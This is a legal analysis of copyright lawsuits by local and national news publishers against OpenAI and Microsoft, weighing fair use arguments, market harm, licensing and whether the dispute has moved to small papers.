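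Lawyers disagree about how far the decision reaches. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, argues in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that it bears on generative AI cases. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticizes the court's treatment of merger, the rule that nobody can own a phrase if there are only a few ways to express the idea. Under that rule, "The board voted 3-2 to sell the firehouse" would have little or no protection, even if copyright covered the rest of the story.

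Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expected other courts to test the reasoning almost immediately. The decision seems most useful to the Richner publishers where ChatGPT does a newspaper's work, such as telling a resident what the board decided last night, but it is less so against a model that also writes code and translates letters.

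### The 2026 filings in the OpenAI litigation

The Justice Department filed a statement in the consolidated litigation on 1 September 2026, three days before the main motions. Claims Journal's *Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026) says it was apparently the US government's first filing in the AI training cases. The statement's full text is in The Intercept's *Intercept Copyright Lawsuit* (2026).

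The department argues that training is "exceedingly transformative" because a developer copies an article so that a model can learn patterns of language, whereas a newspaper publishes it to inform or entertain readers. The department wants Stein to judge training separately from ChatGPT's answers, though it acknowledges that an answer that reproduces a protected work may not be fair use.

Matthew Sag, a copyright scholar, also says the department's conclusion is based on this separation. Whether to make it is probably the most important disagreement in the case. If a judge looks only at the training copy of the firehouse story, nobody reads that copy, so it takes no readers from the newspaper, but if the judge looks at everything OpenAI does with the copy, the story has helped to build a product that people use instead of newspapers.

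The department also argues that a "tiny sliver" of copied answers couldn't justify an order that cut off ChatGPT's other uses. This matters to the Richner publishers because they want the defendants to remove their registered works from existing models. The filing also covers national security and competition with other countries, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits* (2026). Neither concern is a fair use factor in itself, but the Supreme Court has allowed judges to consider the public benefits of copying under the fourth factor.

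Stein doesn't have to defer to the department's reading of the law. The department itself urges him not to defer to the US Copyright Office, whose views on training are less favorable to developers.

On 4 September OpenAI, Microsoft and five groups of news plaintiffs each asked for summary judgment, PPC Land reported. OpenAI divides its argument about news between training and Browse, its feature that lets ChatGPT look up web pages. It says both draw facts from articles and give users answers in new words. It refers Stein to OpenAI (2026), a brief it filed the same day in the book authors' case, for general fair use principles.

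OpenAI asked for oral argument. Neither a hearing nor a ruling on the motions seems to have been reported by early December 2026.

### Purpose, factual content and amount copied

OpenAI's best argument about the purpose of its copying is that nobody reads the training copy of the firehouse story. The paper published the story to tell residents what the board had done, while OpenAI used it, with billions of other pages, to build a general tool. The Second Circuit accepted a similar argument in *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), where it held that Google made fair use of millions of books by scanning them whole to build a search tool that showed only short snippets.

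The publishers' best reply is that OpenAI trains models in order to sell a product that answers questions, including questions about the news. The Copyright Office wrote in a May 2025 report that "training alone is rarely the ultimate purpose", according to Jenner & Block's *US Copyright Office Releases “Pre-Publication Version” of Report on Copyright Issues*. In *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), the Supreme Court held that adding new meaning to a photograph wasn't enough when the new picture served essentially the same commercial purpose, illustrating a magazine article about the same musician.

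OpenAI has the better argument about training. The firehouse story is a very small part of a model that does thousands of unrelated things, and both judges who have ruled on language models found training highly transformative. Its argument about Browse is weaker because when ChatGPT fetches the story to tell a resident how the vote went, it uses it for almost the same purpose as the paper did.

The second factor favors OpenAI too, but probably not by much. OpenAI quotes a leading treatise that says newspapers "typically contain little expression". OpenAI's examples from the older plaintiffs' works include sports results from 1941, a television schedule for the 1976 Winter Olympics and a list of Colorado snow totals. Local papers publish plenty of similar material, such as tax rates, school lunch menus and police logs.

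The publishers could answer that the firehouse story is more than a list, because the reporter decided to include the firefighters and chose how to describe them. OpenAI also needed articles partly for their prose, since a model can't learn to write from a table of votes. The factor rarely decides a case, and Bibas ruled against ROSS even though he thought it favored the company.

The third factor is the amount copied, and the publishers argue that OpenAI copied whole stories. OpenAI again relies on *Google*, in which the Second Circuit gave more weight to how much text the public could see than to how much Google had copied. OpenAI says ChatGPT's users see almost none of the text it copied.

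OpenAI supports this with several tests. Its expert asked models about 710 randomly chosen articles and found no copied text in more than 68,000 answers. He then used prompts designed to force copying from 19 articles and got 2.3 percent of their content on average. The plaintiffs' experts tried much harder, using special versions of the models. By OpenAI's account, they extracted some text from fewer than 2.6 percent of the articles, and on average less than 4.4 percent of each of those articles, which would be fewer than 18 words of a 400-word firehouse story.

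In *Google*, researchers extracted 16 percent of a book, and Google still won. But 16 percent of a book in scattered snippets is hard to read, whereas the first 18 words of a news story often contain the main point. The longest passages found in real chats were 29 and 43 words, and 43 words would be a tenth of the firehouse story. The chat figures come from a party to the case, and the older chat logs that the court ordered OpenAI to produce could show a higher rate.

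Unless the Richner publishers find copied answers from their own papers, the third factor will probably do little to help them.

### Market harm from lost readers

A resident who asks ChatGPT whether the firehouse was sold and gets the right answer may never visit the paper's website. The paper loses a reader, but that loss may not count under copyright law. In *Google*, the Second Circuit considered someone who finds a historical fact in a snippet and therefore doesn't buy the book. It held that such a loss generally concerns something copyright doesn't protect, because Google could have told the person the fact without infringing.

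OpenAI's case on market harm centers on the argument that nobody owns information. It is responding to experts for the older plaintiffs, who say that ChatGPT substitutes for news because it satisfies people's demand for information. OpenAI's argument is strongest against local papers, whose readers often want only the result of a vote, a score or a closing date.

The publishers' best reply is that a chatbot can take more than one fact. An answer that retells the firehouse story in detail, with the chairman and the firefighters, could satisfy someone who would have enjoyed the original. *Comline* supports the publishers if the answer follows the story closely. The Second Circuit also ruled against TVEyes, a service that recorded television broadcasts and let clients search them and watch clips of up to ten minutes (*Fox News v. TVEyes*, 2018). The court found the service somewhat transformative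 but not fair use, because it gave clients nearly everything they wanted from Fox's programs without paying Fox. Unlike those clips, though, ChatGPT's answers usually aren't exact copies.

Training has little to do with the loss of readers. A model that finished training last spring contains nothing about this Tuesday's vote. Its answer about an older vote might replace a visit to the paper's archive, but few people make such visits. OpenAI says that over 95 percent of the *Times* works in the case predate its founding in 2015, and argues that answers drawn from them can't reduce demand for today's news. The Richner publishers' articles may be newer on average, since the publishers' evidence comes from websites, but the same argument would apply to most of those articles.

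Browse is a greater threat to readership because it can find a story on the morning it appears. OpenAI says Browse uses short excerpts that users don't see and limits how many words from one source can appear in an answer. It also says more than 96 percent of the alleged Browse copies were just search results from Microsoft's Bing with a short snippet of each page.

OpenAI also argues that the plaintiffs gave it permission by doing nothing. It announced the name of its Browse software and explained how to block it, and the *Times* waited almost a year to block it. This argument depends on evidence that each publisher knew about the announcement. A judge may accept it against a large company whose engineers manage its blocking instructions. It would be much harder to infer consent from inaction by *The Rye Record*, whose three employees may never have heard of the announcement.

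### Market harm from lost license fees

If OpenAI should have paid to use the firehouse story, the paper lost that fee even if it lost no readers. Copyright doesn't protect facts such as the result of the vote, but this argument still applies because OpenAI copied the entire text.

Critics usually object that this argument is circular. A newspaper can demand a fee only if OpenAI needs permission, and OpenAI needs permission only if the copying isn't fair use. To count the unpaid fee as harm, a judge has to assume that the copying isn't fair use, which is the question being decided. If unpaid fees counted as harm, every copier would lose under the fourth factor, since an owner can always say it would have accepted payment.

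In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), the Second Circuit considered whether scientists at the oil company could photocopy journal articles for their files. The court counted the publishers' lost licensing fees against fair use because a working system for licensing photocopies already existed. It limited this reasoning to markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". Judge Dennis Jacobs dissented and called the reasoning circular. In 2026, he also dissented from the decision that revived Raw Story's case against OpenAI.

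*Texaco* binds the Manhattan court, so the publishers can point to the many licensing deals that AI companies have signed. But OpenAI trained GPT-2 and GPT-3 years before its first major news deal in July 2023, which helps its defense. For those models, a judge would have to decide whether a licensing market was already likely to develop. The publishers have a stronger claim over newer models.

A potential market counts under the law, so the Richner publishers don't need to have received an offer. But AI companies increasingly prefer current articles to training rights, which could weaken the publishers' claim. The Justice Department also says that even if training is fair use, publishers can still sell access to paywalled or real-time material.

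Judges have also split on whether lost licensing fees for training count as market harm. Alsup and Chhabria refused to count them. Bibas took the opposite view in ROSS, writing that "the effect on a potential market for AI training data is enough" (Ballard Spahr, 2025), so Thomson Reuters didn't need to have sold such data.

OpenAI's best answer in New York to the argument about lost licensing fees is *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006), in which a book publisher had reproduced old concert posters in a history of the Grateful Dead. The Second Circuit found the use transformative and held that the posters' owner couldn't claim lost fees for a transformative use, even though the book publisher had first tried to buy a license. Under that rule, if a court found training highly transformative, the newspapers would lose most of their licensing argument too. Lost fees are still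 probably their best argument about training, because they wouldn't have to prove that they lost readers.

### Market dilution

Under Chhabria's theory of market dilution, a model can harm the market for a work without reproducing any of it. For example, a website could use AI to write 40 stories a day about our invented town from meeting minutes, property records and police logs, without copying a sentence from the local paper. The site could still sell cheap advertising to the same hardware store and car dealer, leaving the paper unable to afford its reporter.

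Chhabria thought this could count under the fourth factor because a language model can produce so many competing works so quickly. He acknowledged that no court had decided a case on this theory. The Copyright Office appeared to endorse something similar in its 2025 report, although the Justice Department says the report's reasoning was thin.

The department calls Chhabria's analysis "deeply flawed". It argues that he treated training and answers as one use, and counted competition from works that weren't similar to the originals. Its example is Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how the sentences worked. It says that by Chhabria's logic, she would have owed Hemingway for everything she later published. The comparison leaves out Chhabria's main reason for treating AI differently, which is that AI can produce far more text than a writer like Didion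 could.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which supports OpenAI in the *Times* case, objects that copyright protects authors from copying, not from competition. If the 40 stories contain nothing the local paper owns, their success isn't a copyright injury, and copyright is supposed to encourage new works. In ROSS, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2025) and several library groups had also urged the Third Circuit to rule for the AI developer.

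This is a strong legal objection. The fourth factor refers broadly to the effect on the work's market, but courts have usually looked for a substitute that takes protected expression. Ruling for the newspapers on dilution alone would require Stein to go further than any New York court has.

The dilution theory also fits local news somewhat awkwardly. A model can generate any number of romance novels without new facts, but it can't report a vote until somebody records it. Dilution is plausible where towns post minutes and videos online, but much less so for stories that depend on a conversation in the parking lot after the meeting.

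It would also be hard to attribute the competing site to any one newspaper's articles, because a model trained without the *McCook Gazette* could presumably write the same 40 stories. The publishers' best response is that the Supreme Court tells judges to consider what would happen if everyone copied in the same way. A model trained without any local newspapers might write noticeably worse local news.

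### What a ruling would mean for the Richner suit

The Manhattan court must follow decisions of the Supreme Court and the Second Circuit, including *Warhol*, *Google*, *Texaco* and *TVEyes*. Another judge there may find the California rulings, the ROSS decision or any ruling by Stein in the *Times* case persuasive, but does not have to follow them.

The Richner publishers have one advantage as outsiders. An OpenAI win wouldn't bind them, because they had no chance to argue, but if OpenAI loses and the judgment becomes final, they could ask the court to stop OpenAI from disputing the same issues again. The Supreme Court allowed this in *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979), but left it to the trial judge's discretion and warned against rewarding plaintiffs who could easily have joined the earlier case. This approach would probably work better for shared questions, such as how OpenAI trained its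 models, than for harm to a particular paper's market.

Stein's reasoning may matter as much as the result. OpenAI argues that the *Times* can't have been harmed because it has more revenue and subscribers than ever. If Stein accepts that, a shrinking weekly could still bring better evidence of harm, as other authors still can after *Kadrey*. But if he rules that losing readers to factual answers never counts as harm, better evidence of lost readers won't help.

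Suppose that Stein holds that training on news is fair use and the Second Circuit agrees. The Richner claims would then stand roughly as follows:

| Claim | Who brings it | After a fair use win on training |
|---|---|---|
| Copying articles for training | Five publishers | Probably lost |
| Taking articles from behind paywalls | Five publishers | Might survive if the court treats it separately |
| Copying articles to answer users' questions | Five publishers | Could survive, unless the court also approves Browse |
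| Answers that repeat or closely follow an article | Five publishers | Could survive, but they need examples |
| Vicarious infringement | Five publishers | Survives only with one of the claims above |
| Removing copyright management information (CMI) | All 35 publishers | Probably lost |

The paywall claim has some support from *Bartz*, because Alsup considered how Anthropic obtained books separately from the training. But copying a page that a newspaper's own server sent is less obviously wrong than downloading a pirated book.

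The claims over chatbot answers are the most likely to survive, since even the Justice Department separates them from training. If only those claims survive, the *Valley News*'s publisher would still have something to pursue, but the thirty publishers that list no registered works would have very little. In a separate ruling in *Kadrey*, Judge Chhabria held that removing copyright management information isn't unlawful if it serves a fair use.

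Those thirty could lose even if OpenAI's fair use defense fails, because OpenAI also argues that it never intended to remove CMI. It says its software was extracting useful text and left out bylines only because they were elsewhere on the page.

The argument about intent relies on *McGucken v. Shutterstock*, which the Second Circuit decided in 2026. Shutterstock, a stock photo company, had stripped hidden information from every image that users uploaded, mainly to avoid viruses and protect personal data. The court ruled for the company because its reasons had nothing to do with infringement. That precedent binds the Manhattan court, and OpenAI's explanation that it wanted clean text seems similar to Shutterstock's. To avoid the same result, the thirty publishers would need evidence that OpenAI also wanted to hide where the articles came from.

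If the fair use defense fails, the five publishers with registered works would have a strong claim over training. Registering late could then be worthwhile for an unregistered paper like the one that covered the firehouse vote, even without statutory damages, because the paper would no longer have to prove why OpenAI left out the reporter's name.

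## Whether the AI copyright fight has moved to "Main Street"

The rulings that matter most to the Richner publishers will come in cases that larger news organizations started. Some commentators nevertheless think the center of the dispute is moving toward small papers. *AI Copyright Wars Shift To Main Street* (Haeberle, 2026) calls the Richner suit "a critical shift" because earlier legal battles "featured global publishing giants" and this one features local businesses.

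Michael Haeberle's article is a short commentary for the Patterson Law Firm, an eighteen-lawyer firm that handles business trials. It appeared on 10 July 2026, sixteen days after the publishers sued. He supports the "Main Street" claim with a summary of their complaint. He cites no other newspaper suit and doesn't mention that only five of the 35 publishers claim infringement. He also repeats the publishers' mistake about the House of Lords, calling a written submission "testimony from OpenAI leadership".

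"Main Street" also seems to mean local businesses, since the article ends with advice to business owners in Chicago and the rest of Illinois. Haeberle warns that a company using AI could face copyright disputes over what the software writes, and suggests checking whether the vendor promises to cover the cost. The advice is sensible, but the Richner publishers sued only OpenAI and Microsoft, not their customers, so the case is weak evidence that ordinary businesses are at risk.

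Other commentators make narrower claims. The Next Web's *Nearly 400 local newspapers sue OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright* describes the suit as the first time local and regional papers "have moved together at this size". PYMNTS's *AI Copyright Fight Expands as Regional Newspapers Target OpenAI, Microsoft* (2026) says the dispute is "spreading beyond national media groups". No legal analyst seems to have disputed Haeberle directly, but Axios reported in September that people around the world were still watching the *Times* case because it was likely to set the precedent.

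Whether the AI copyright fight has moved to "Main Street" depends partly on who is suing, whether small papers make different legal arguments from large ones, and whether they want a different outcome.

### Who has sued, and when

These are the main suits by US news publishers that bear on the claim:

| Date | Plaintiffs | Defendants | Kind of publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2023 | Helena World Chronicle | Google | Small-town papers in Arkansas |
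| 27 December 2023 | *The New York Times* | OpenAI, Microsoft | National daily |
| 28 February 2024 | The Intercept, Raw Story, AlterNet | OpenAI, and Microsoft in The Intercept's case | Online news sites |
| 30 April 2024 | Eight Alden dailies | OpenAI, Microsoft | Big-city and regional dailies |
| 26 November 2025 | Nine more Alden papers | OpenAI, Microsoft | Regional dailies |
| 24 June 2026 | The 35 Richner publishers | OpenAI, Microsoft | Nearly 400 local and regional outlets |
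| 4 September 2026 | *The Seattle Times*, *Newsday* | OpenAI, Microsoft | Large regional dailies |
| 16 September 2026 | 26 more clients of the Richner publishers' lawyers | OpenAI, Microsoft | Mostly small outlets |
| 2 October 2026 | Emmerich Newspapers and others | OpenAI, Microsoft | Small-town papers, mainly in Mississippi |
| October 2026 | USA Today Co. | OpenAI | Large national chain |

The number of plaintiffs has grown. In March 2025, Axios' *Alden newspapers slam OpenAI's, Google's AI proposals* (2025) described Alden and the *Times* as two of the few news companies that had chosen to sue. By September 2026, publishers had brought more than a dozen cases, according to Abu-Fadel's *Seattle Times and Newsday join publisher AI lawsuits against OpenAI, Microsoft* (2026). But that count includes the how-to website wikiHow and an Argentine publisher, so local newspapers account for only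 part of the growth.

Regional papers began suing more than two years before the Richner suit. The eight Alden dailies that sued in April 2024 included the *Chicago Tribune*, *The Denver Post* and the *Orlando Sentinel*, and Alden hadn't ruled out adding more of its 60-odd dailies, Axios reported. Alden added nine in November 2025, including the *Hartford Courant* and Boulder's *Daily Camera*, according to Infrastructure Brief. Those nine asked for more than $10 billion.

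Alden's lawyers had already presented their case as a defense of local news. According to MediaPost, their 2024 complaint accused the defendants of taking the work of people at "local newspapers", on whose reporting "local communities rely". The Richner publishers make the same argument more convincingly, because most of them are independent and Alden is a hedge fund.

### The small-town paper that sued first

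Helena World Chronicle LLC, a small-town company that then published two Arkansas newspapers, sued Google sixteen days before the *Times* sued OpenAI. It accused Google of abusing its dominance of search, as Bloomberg Law's *Google Faces Lawsuit From News Publisher Over Search Ad Monopoly* (2023) reported. It hoped to represent other publishers in a class action.

The company's co-owner, Andrew Bagley, is a "Main Street" publisher. He told Dudley (2026), in *Publishers lose Google case, for now*, that he puts out three weeklies with two part-time staff and some freelancers. He is also the athletic director at a community college, where he teaches history. Owners of dozens of newspapers joined his suit.

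The antitrust case came to include AI. The publishers alleged that Google would send them search traffic only if they supplied news for it to republish and use in AI training. They warned of a "death blow" to the news industry, and the Richner publishers later warned of a "death knell".

Judge Amit Mehta dismissed the case in March 2026. *US judge dismisses Google monopoly claim brought by local publishers* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that Mehta found the publishers had suffered any losses as news publishers, not as competitors or customers in the search market. They also tried to show that Google had 66 percent of the online news market by counting every visit to Google and YouTube, whatever the visitor was looking for. Mehta called this "utterly fanciful". He rejected the AI argument because an illegal tie normally forces a customer to buy one product to get another, and these publishers were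 supplying their articles, not buying anything.

Copyright law avoids those problems because an owner who proves copying doesn't have to define a market or show that the copier dominates it. This probably helps explain why Emmerich Newspapers, Bagley's fellow plaintiff against Google, sued OpenAI and Microsoft about six months after losing that case.

Emmerich publishes 25 print newspapers and says it is the only source of local news in most of its markets, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI, Microsoft Sued by Mississippi Papers Over ChatGPT* (2026). Emmerich sued in Mississippi with the owner of the *Ojai Valley News* in California and four companies that publish regional titles such as *Delta Magazine*. The suit supports Haeberle's view better than anything in his article, because small publishers brought it without either the *Times* or the Richner coalition. The case may still be moved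 to Manhattan, because the judicial panel that gathered the earlier cases there could send this one too.

### The Seattle Times and Newsday

The next newspapers to sue after the Richner publishers were much larger. *The Seattle Times* has about 108,000 digital-only subscribers and 100,000 print buyers, roughly 26 times the *Valley News*'s combined total. *Newsday* is one of the ten largest US dailies by circulation, and its website gets 51 million page views a month. The Seattle Times Company and Newsday say in their complaint that they have won 30 Pulitzer Prizes between them.

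Both papers are regional, and one family has owned *The Seattle Times* since 1896. But they say they have "transformed and modernized", whereas the Richner publishers emphasize how fragile local journalism is. Each description helps the legal case of the publishers making it. A healthy newspaper can show that it has a market worth protecting, and a struggling one can more easily show harm, if it can also show that AI caused some of it.

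*Newsday* may be a better test of the paywall allegation than any Richner paper, because it has kept all its own articles behind a paywall since August 2022. If OpenAI's data contains full *Newsday* articles from after that date, OpenAI or someone else probably got around the paywall, although a subscriber or another website could also have posted copies. *The Seattle Times* still lets readers open one page for free, and the *Valley News* evidently lets in many casual readers, so copies of their articles would be weaker evidence.

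The two papers are asking for more than the Richner publishers are. They want the court to impound or destroy the defendants' datasets and models, according to SentiSense's *Seattle Times and Newsday sue OpenAI and Microsoft*. Microsoft replied that 8.2 million Copilot chat logs show little word-for-word reuse.

### Which cases will set the rules

Small papers may be filing more of the suits, but judges are still deciding the main questions in older ones. In December 2025, Stein's *Order* (2025) told the nine Alden papers that had just sued to explain why their case shouldn't wait for summary judgment in the suits by the *Times*, the *Daily News*, the Center for Investigative Reporting and The Intercept. The nine papers agreed to wait, and so did the publisher of *U.S. News & World Report*, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *U.S. News & World Report, California Newspapers agree to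 stay lawsuits* (2025).

On 29 June 2026, five days after the Richner publishers sued, a New York federal judge asked them why their case shouldn't also wait, according to the legal news service Mealey's in *Judge: Publishers Must Explain Why AI Copyright Suit Should Not Be Stayed* (2026). The judge is probably Sidney Stein, because the order closely resembles his earlier one. The publishers' answer doesn't seem to have been reported, but they are unlikely to have persuaded him to let their case go ahead of the others.

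None of the four lead cases involves a small-town paper. The closest are the eight Alden dailies, which have far larger audiences than most of the Richner papers. So the evidence about readers, license fees and market harm that shapes the first ruling will come mainly from publishers whose businesses look quite different from the *McCook Gazette*'s.

### How new the legal claims are

The Richner publishers don't present their legal arguments as new. Richner Communications and the others write that theirs "is not a case of first impression", meaning that it doesn't raise a question new to the courts. They twice describe earlier news suits as "substantially identical". Their complaint in fact contains fewer kinds of claim than either the *Times*'s or the *Daily News*'s:

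| Claim | *The New York Times* (2023) | *Daily News* and other Alden dailies (2024) | Richner publishers (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct infringement | Yes | Yes | Five publishers |
| Vicarious infringement | Yes | Yes | Five publishers |
| Contributory infringement | Yes | Yes | No |
| Removal of copyright management information (CMI) | Yes | Yes | All 35, against OpenAI only |
| Unfair competition by misappropriation | Yes | Yes | No |
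| Trademark dilution | Yes | Yes | No |

The Richner publishers had a reason to leave out misappropriation, since Stein had already dismissed that claim in the older cases. After that ruling, Alden's executive editor, Frank Pine, said the dismissed claims did "not undermine the main thrust" of the papers' case, according to MediaPost's *Court Refuses To Dismiss Copyright Suit By Newspapers Against OpenAI, Microsoft*. The Richner complaint mostly sticks to that main thrust. It also omits contributory infringement, which means knowingly helping someone else infringe, although Law360 reported that Stein had let the older plaintiffs keep that claim.

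Trademark dilution depends more on a newspaper's size. It covers uses that weaken a famous name or damage its reputation, and federal law requires that the general public across the country recognize the name. Alden's papers made this claim partly because ChatGPT had attributed invented statements to them. In one answer, it credited *The Denver Post* with research showing that smoking could cure asthma. *The Seattle Times* and *Newsday* also claim dilution and argue that their names have national reputations. *The Rye Record* could hardly argue that, even if a chatbot made similar false attributions to it.

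Some of the Richner publishers' wording also appeared in earlier complaints. In November 2025 the nine Alden papers wrote that most earlier suits had "survived motions to dismiss largely intact", according to MediaPost's *Nine Publishers Sue OpenAI And Microsoft For Alleged Copyright Violations*. The Richner publishers used the same phrase seven months later. The 2024 Alden complaint had already quoted OpenAI's written evidence to the House of Lords. Lawyers routinely borrow from complaints that have worked, which saves small clients money but makes a legal "shift" harder to see.

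An unusually large number of the plaintiffs depend on the CMI claim alone. Fortune (2024) reported that The Intercept, Raw Story and AlterNet also relied on that claim alone when they sued in February 2024, because they hadn't registered their articles. But those were online publications, whereas most of the Richner papers have print editions that they could have registered.

### Whether small and large publishers want the same ruling

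Large and small publishers both want a ruling that AI companies need permission to train on news, but they may disagree about whether to wait for one. OpenAI could offer the *Times* enough money to settle, which would end the best-funded case without a decision. The Richner publishers would then lose a possible precedent that they couldn't afford to win themselves. The other lead plaintiffs could continue, but with less money.

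In its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), the Justice Department says the fees would "disproportionately benefit legacy media outlets" with many articles. It adds that only the largest technology companies might be able to pay, which would leave fewer AI developers. Small papers would then have fewer possible buyers and less bargaining power.

The department's contrast between "legacy" and "independent" outlets doesn't fit local newspapers well, though it is probably right that large publishers would get the biggest payments. The *Daily Hampshire Gazette* dates to 1786 and the *McCook Gazette* to 1911. Both belong to companies in the Richner suit, and neither seems to be what the department means by a "mainstream media company." Paying by volume would reward any paper with a long online archive, and recent startups would be the most likely to miss out.

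If the country's 5,400 newspapers average as many words as the Richner titles do in the public dataset C4, together they have about 17 times as much text as the imaginary national daily in the earlier licensing example. Local papers as a group could therefore get most of the licensing money, though each would get little.

The department's argument also assumes that publishers would be paid by volume, which depends on the terms of the deal. Anthropic's settlement with authors pays about the same for each book, however long or famous it is. Under a similar rule for news, a 250-word story about a school budget would earn about as much as a 5,000-word investigation.

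A flat price per article would still favor publishers with the most articles. The plaintiffs in the older cases assert rights in 10.8 million works, about 45 times the estimated number of Richner articles in C4, though the two figures count different things. A flat price per newspaper would instead favor the Richner publishers, who would have nearly 400 shares to the *Times*'s one.

The *Times* would never accept equal payments per newspaper, but OpenAI can settle each lawsuit separately, and the Richner publishers can divide their own settlement by title if they all agree. This is the best answer to the argument that a victory would enrich only large publishers, because the small papers, by suing for themselves, no longer depend on the *Times* to negotiate terms that suit them. They would still have to persuade OpenAI to pay them a meaningful sum, and thirty of them currently have only one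 legal claim to help them do that.

A win for OpenAI wouldn't end the inequality either, since large publishers already dominate the market for access to current and paywalled articles.

The department also mentions that President Trump has encouraged Congress to consider licensing systems in which rights holders negotiate collectively, but without deciding when AI companies need a license. Such a system could help small papers more directly, because they could bargain together with less fear of antitrust law. But if AI companies could still train on their work without paying, the companies would have little reason to bargain.

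### Whether small newsrooms would lose useful tools

Spence Purnell of the R Street Institute expects license fees to make AI tools more expensive for small newsrooms. His examples include software for searching public records and chatbots that answer readers' questions from a newspaper's own archive and link to the original articles. Such tools lower the cost of covering a school board, which the R Street Institute calls "exactly what a two-person newsroom needs".

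OpenAI makes a similar argument on its page about the *Times* lawsuit, where it credits fair use with giving local newsrooms "the tools to reach new audiences". It says the *Times*'s business is "healthier than ever" and acknowledges that other publishers have financial problems, but says these began before ChatGPT. Pointing to the plaintiff's wealth works well against the *Times* but would be awkward against a weekly with three employees.

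Purnell's point about cost is reasonable, but his evidence comes partly from larger newsrooms. One of his examples is the Lenfest Institute's program, whose first grants went to big-city dailies, including the two that have since sued its funders. Prices also might not rise much, because developers could absorb some of the license fees to keep customers.

Purnell writes that newsrooms "never party to this case" would bear the costs. That is accurate for the *Times* case, his subject, but when the article appeared on 21 September 2026, the publishers of nearly 400 local outlets had been suing the same defendants for three months, and 26 more publishers had filed the previous week. These owners presumably knew that AI tools could save them money. Zack Richner's company sued even though he had said publicly that the tools might help journalists.

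Still, the Richner coalition's titles are only about 7 percent of the country's newspapers. The other papers would receive nothing from a settlement, and they too would face any increase in the price of AI tools. Purnell's warning applies much better to those papers than to the plaintiffs.

### Whether journalists would share the money

Ben Werdmuller, who writes about technology and newsrooms, argues in *Two more newsrooms are suing OpenAI. It's complicated* that publishers' lawsuits protect corporate interests. He calls any reward for journalists, most of whom don't own their articles, "effectively a trickle-down benefit".

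Werdmuller accuses the AI companies of "strip-mining culture", but he worries that broader copyright would also give more power to corporations such as Disney. He thinks AI licensing income helps reporters mainly by keeping their employers in business.

His objection fits a large chain such as Ogden Newspapers better than a very small paper. Bagley writes stories for the papers he co-owns, so money paid to the publisher would go partly to one of its journalists. At *The Rye Record*, a payment that kept the paper open would save three jobs, though the owner would still decide what to do with it.

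The Richner publishers say their losses make it harder to "attract and retain journalism talent", which gives staff reporters at least an indirect stake in the result. Freelancers, on whom *The New York Amsterdam News* relies heavily, may be in a stronger position, because they may still own the copyright in their articles if they never signed it over.

Werdmuller suggests that unions negotiate over AI, as the Writers Guild of America has done in Hollywood. The Guild's 2026 contract gives writers notice when studios plan to train models on their work, and a right to discuss payment. It doesn't guarantee them any money, and many journalists have no union. But unionized journalists could ask for a fixed share of AI income now, while the lawsuits are undecided and owners may never receive any.
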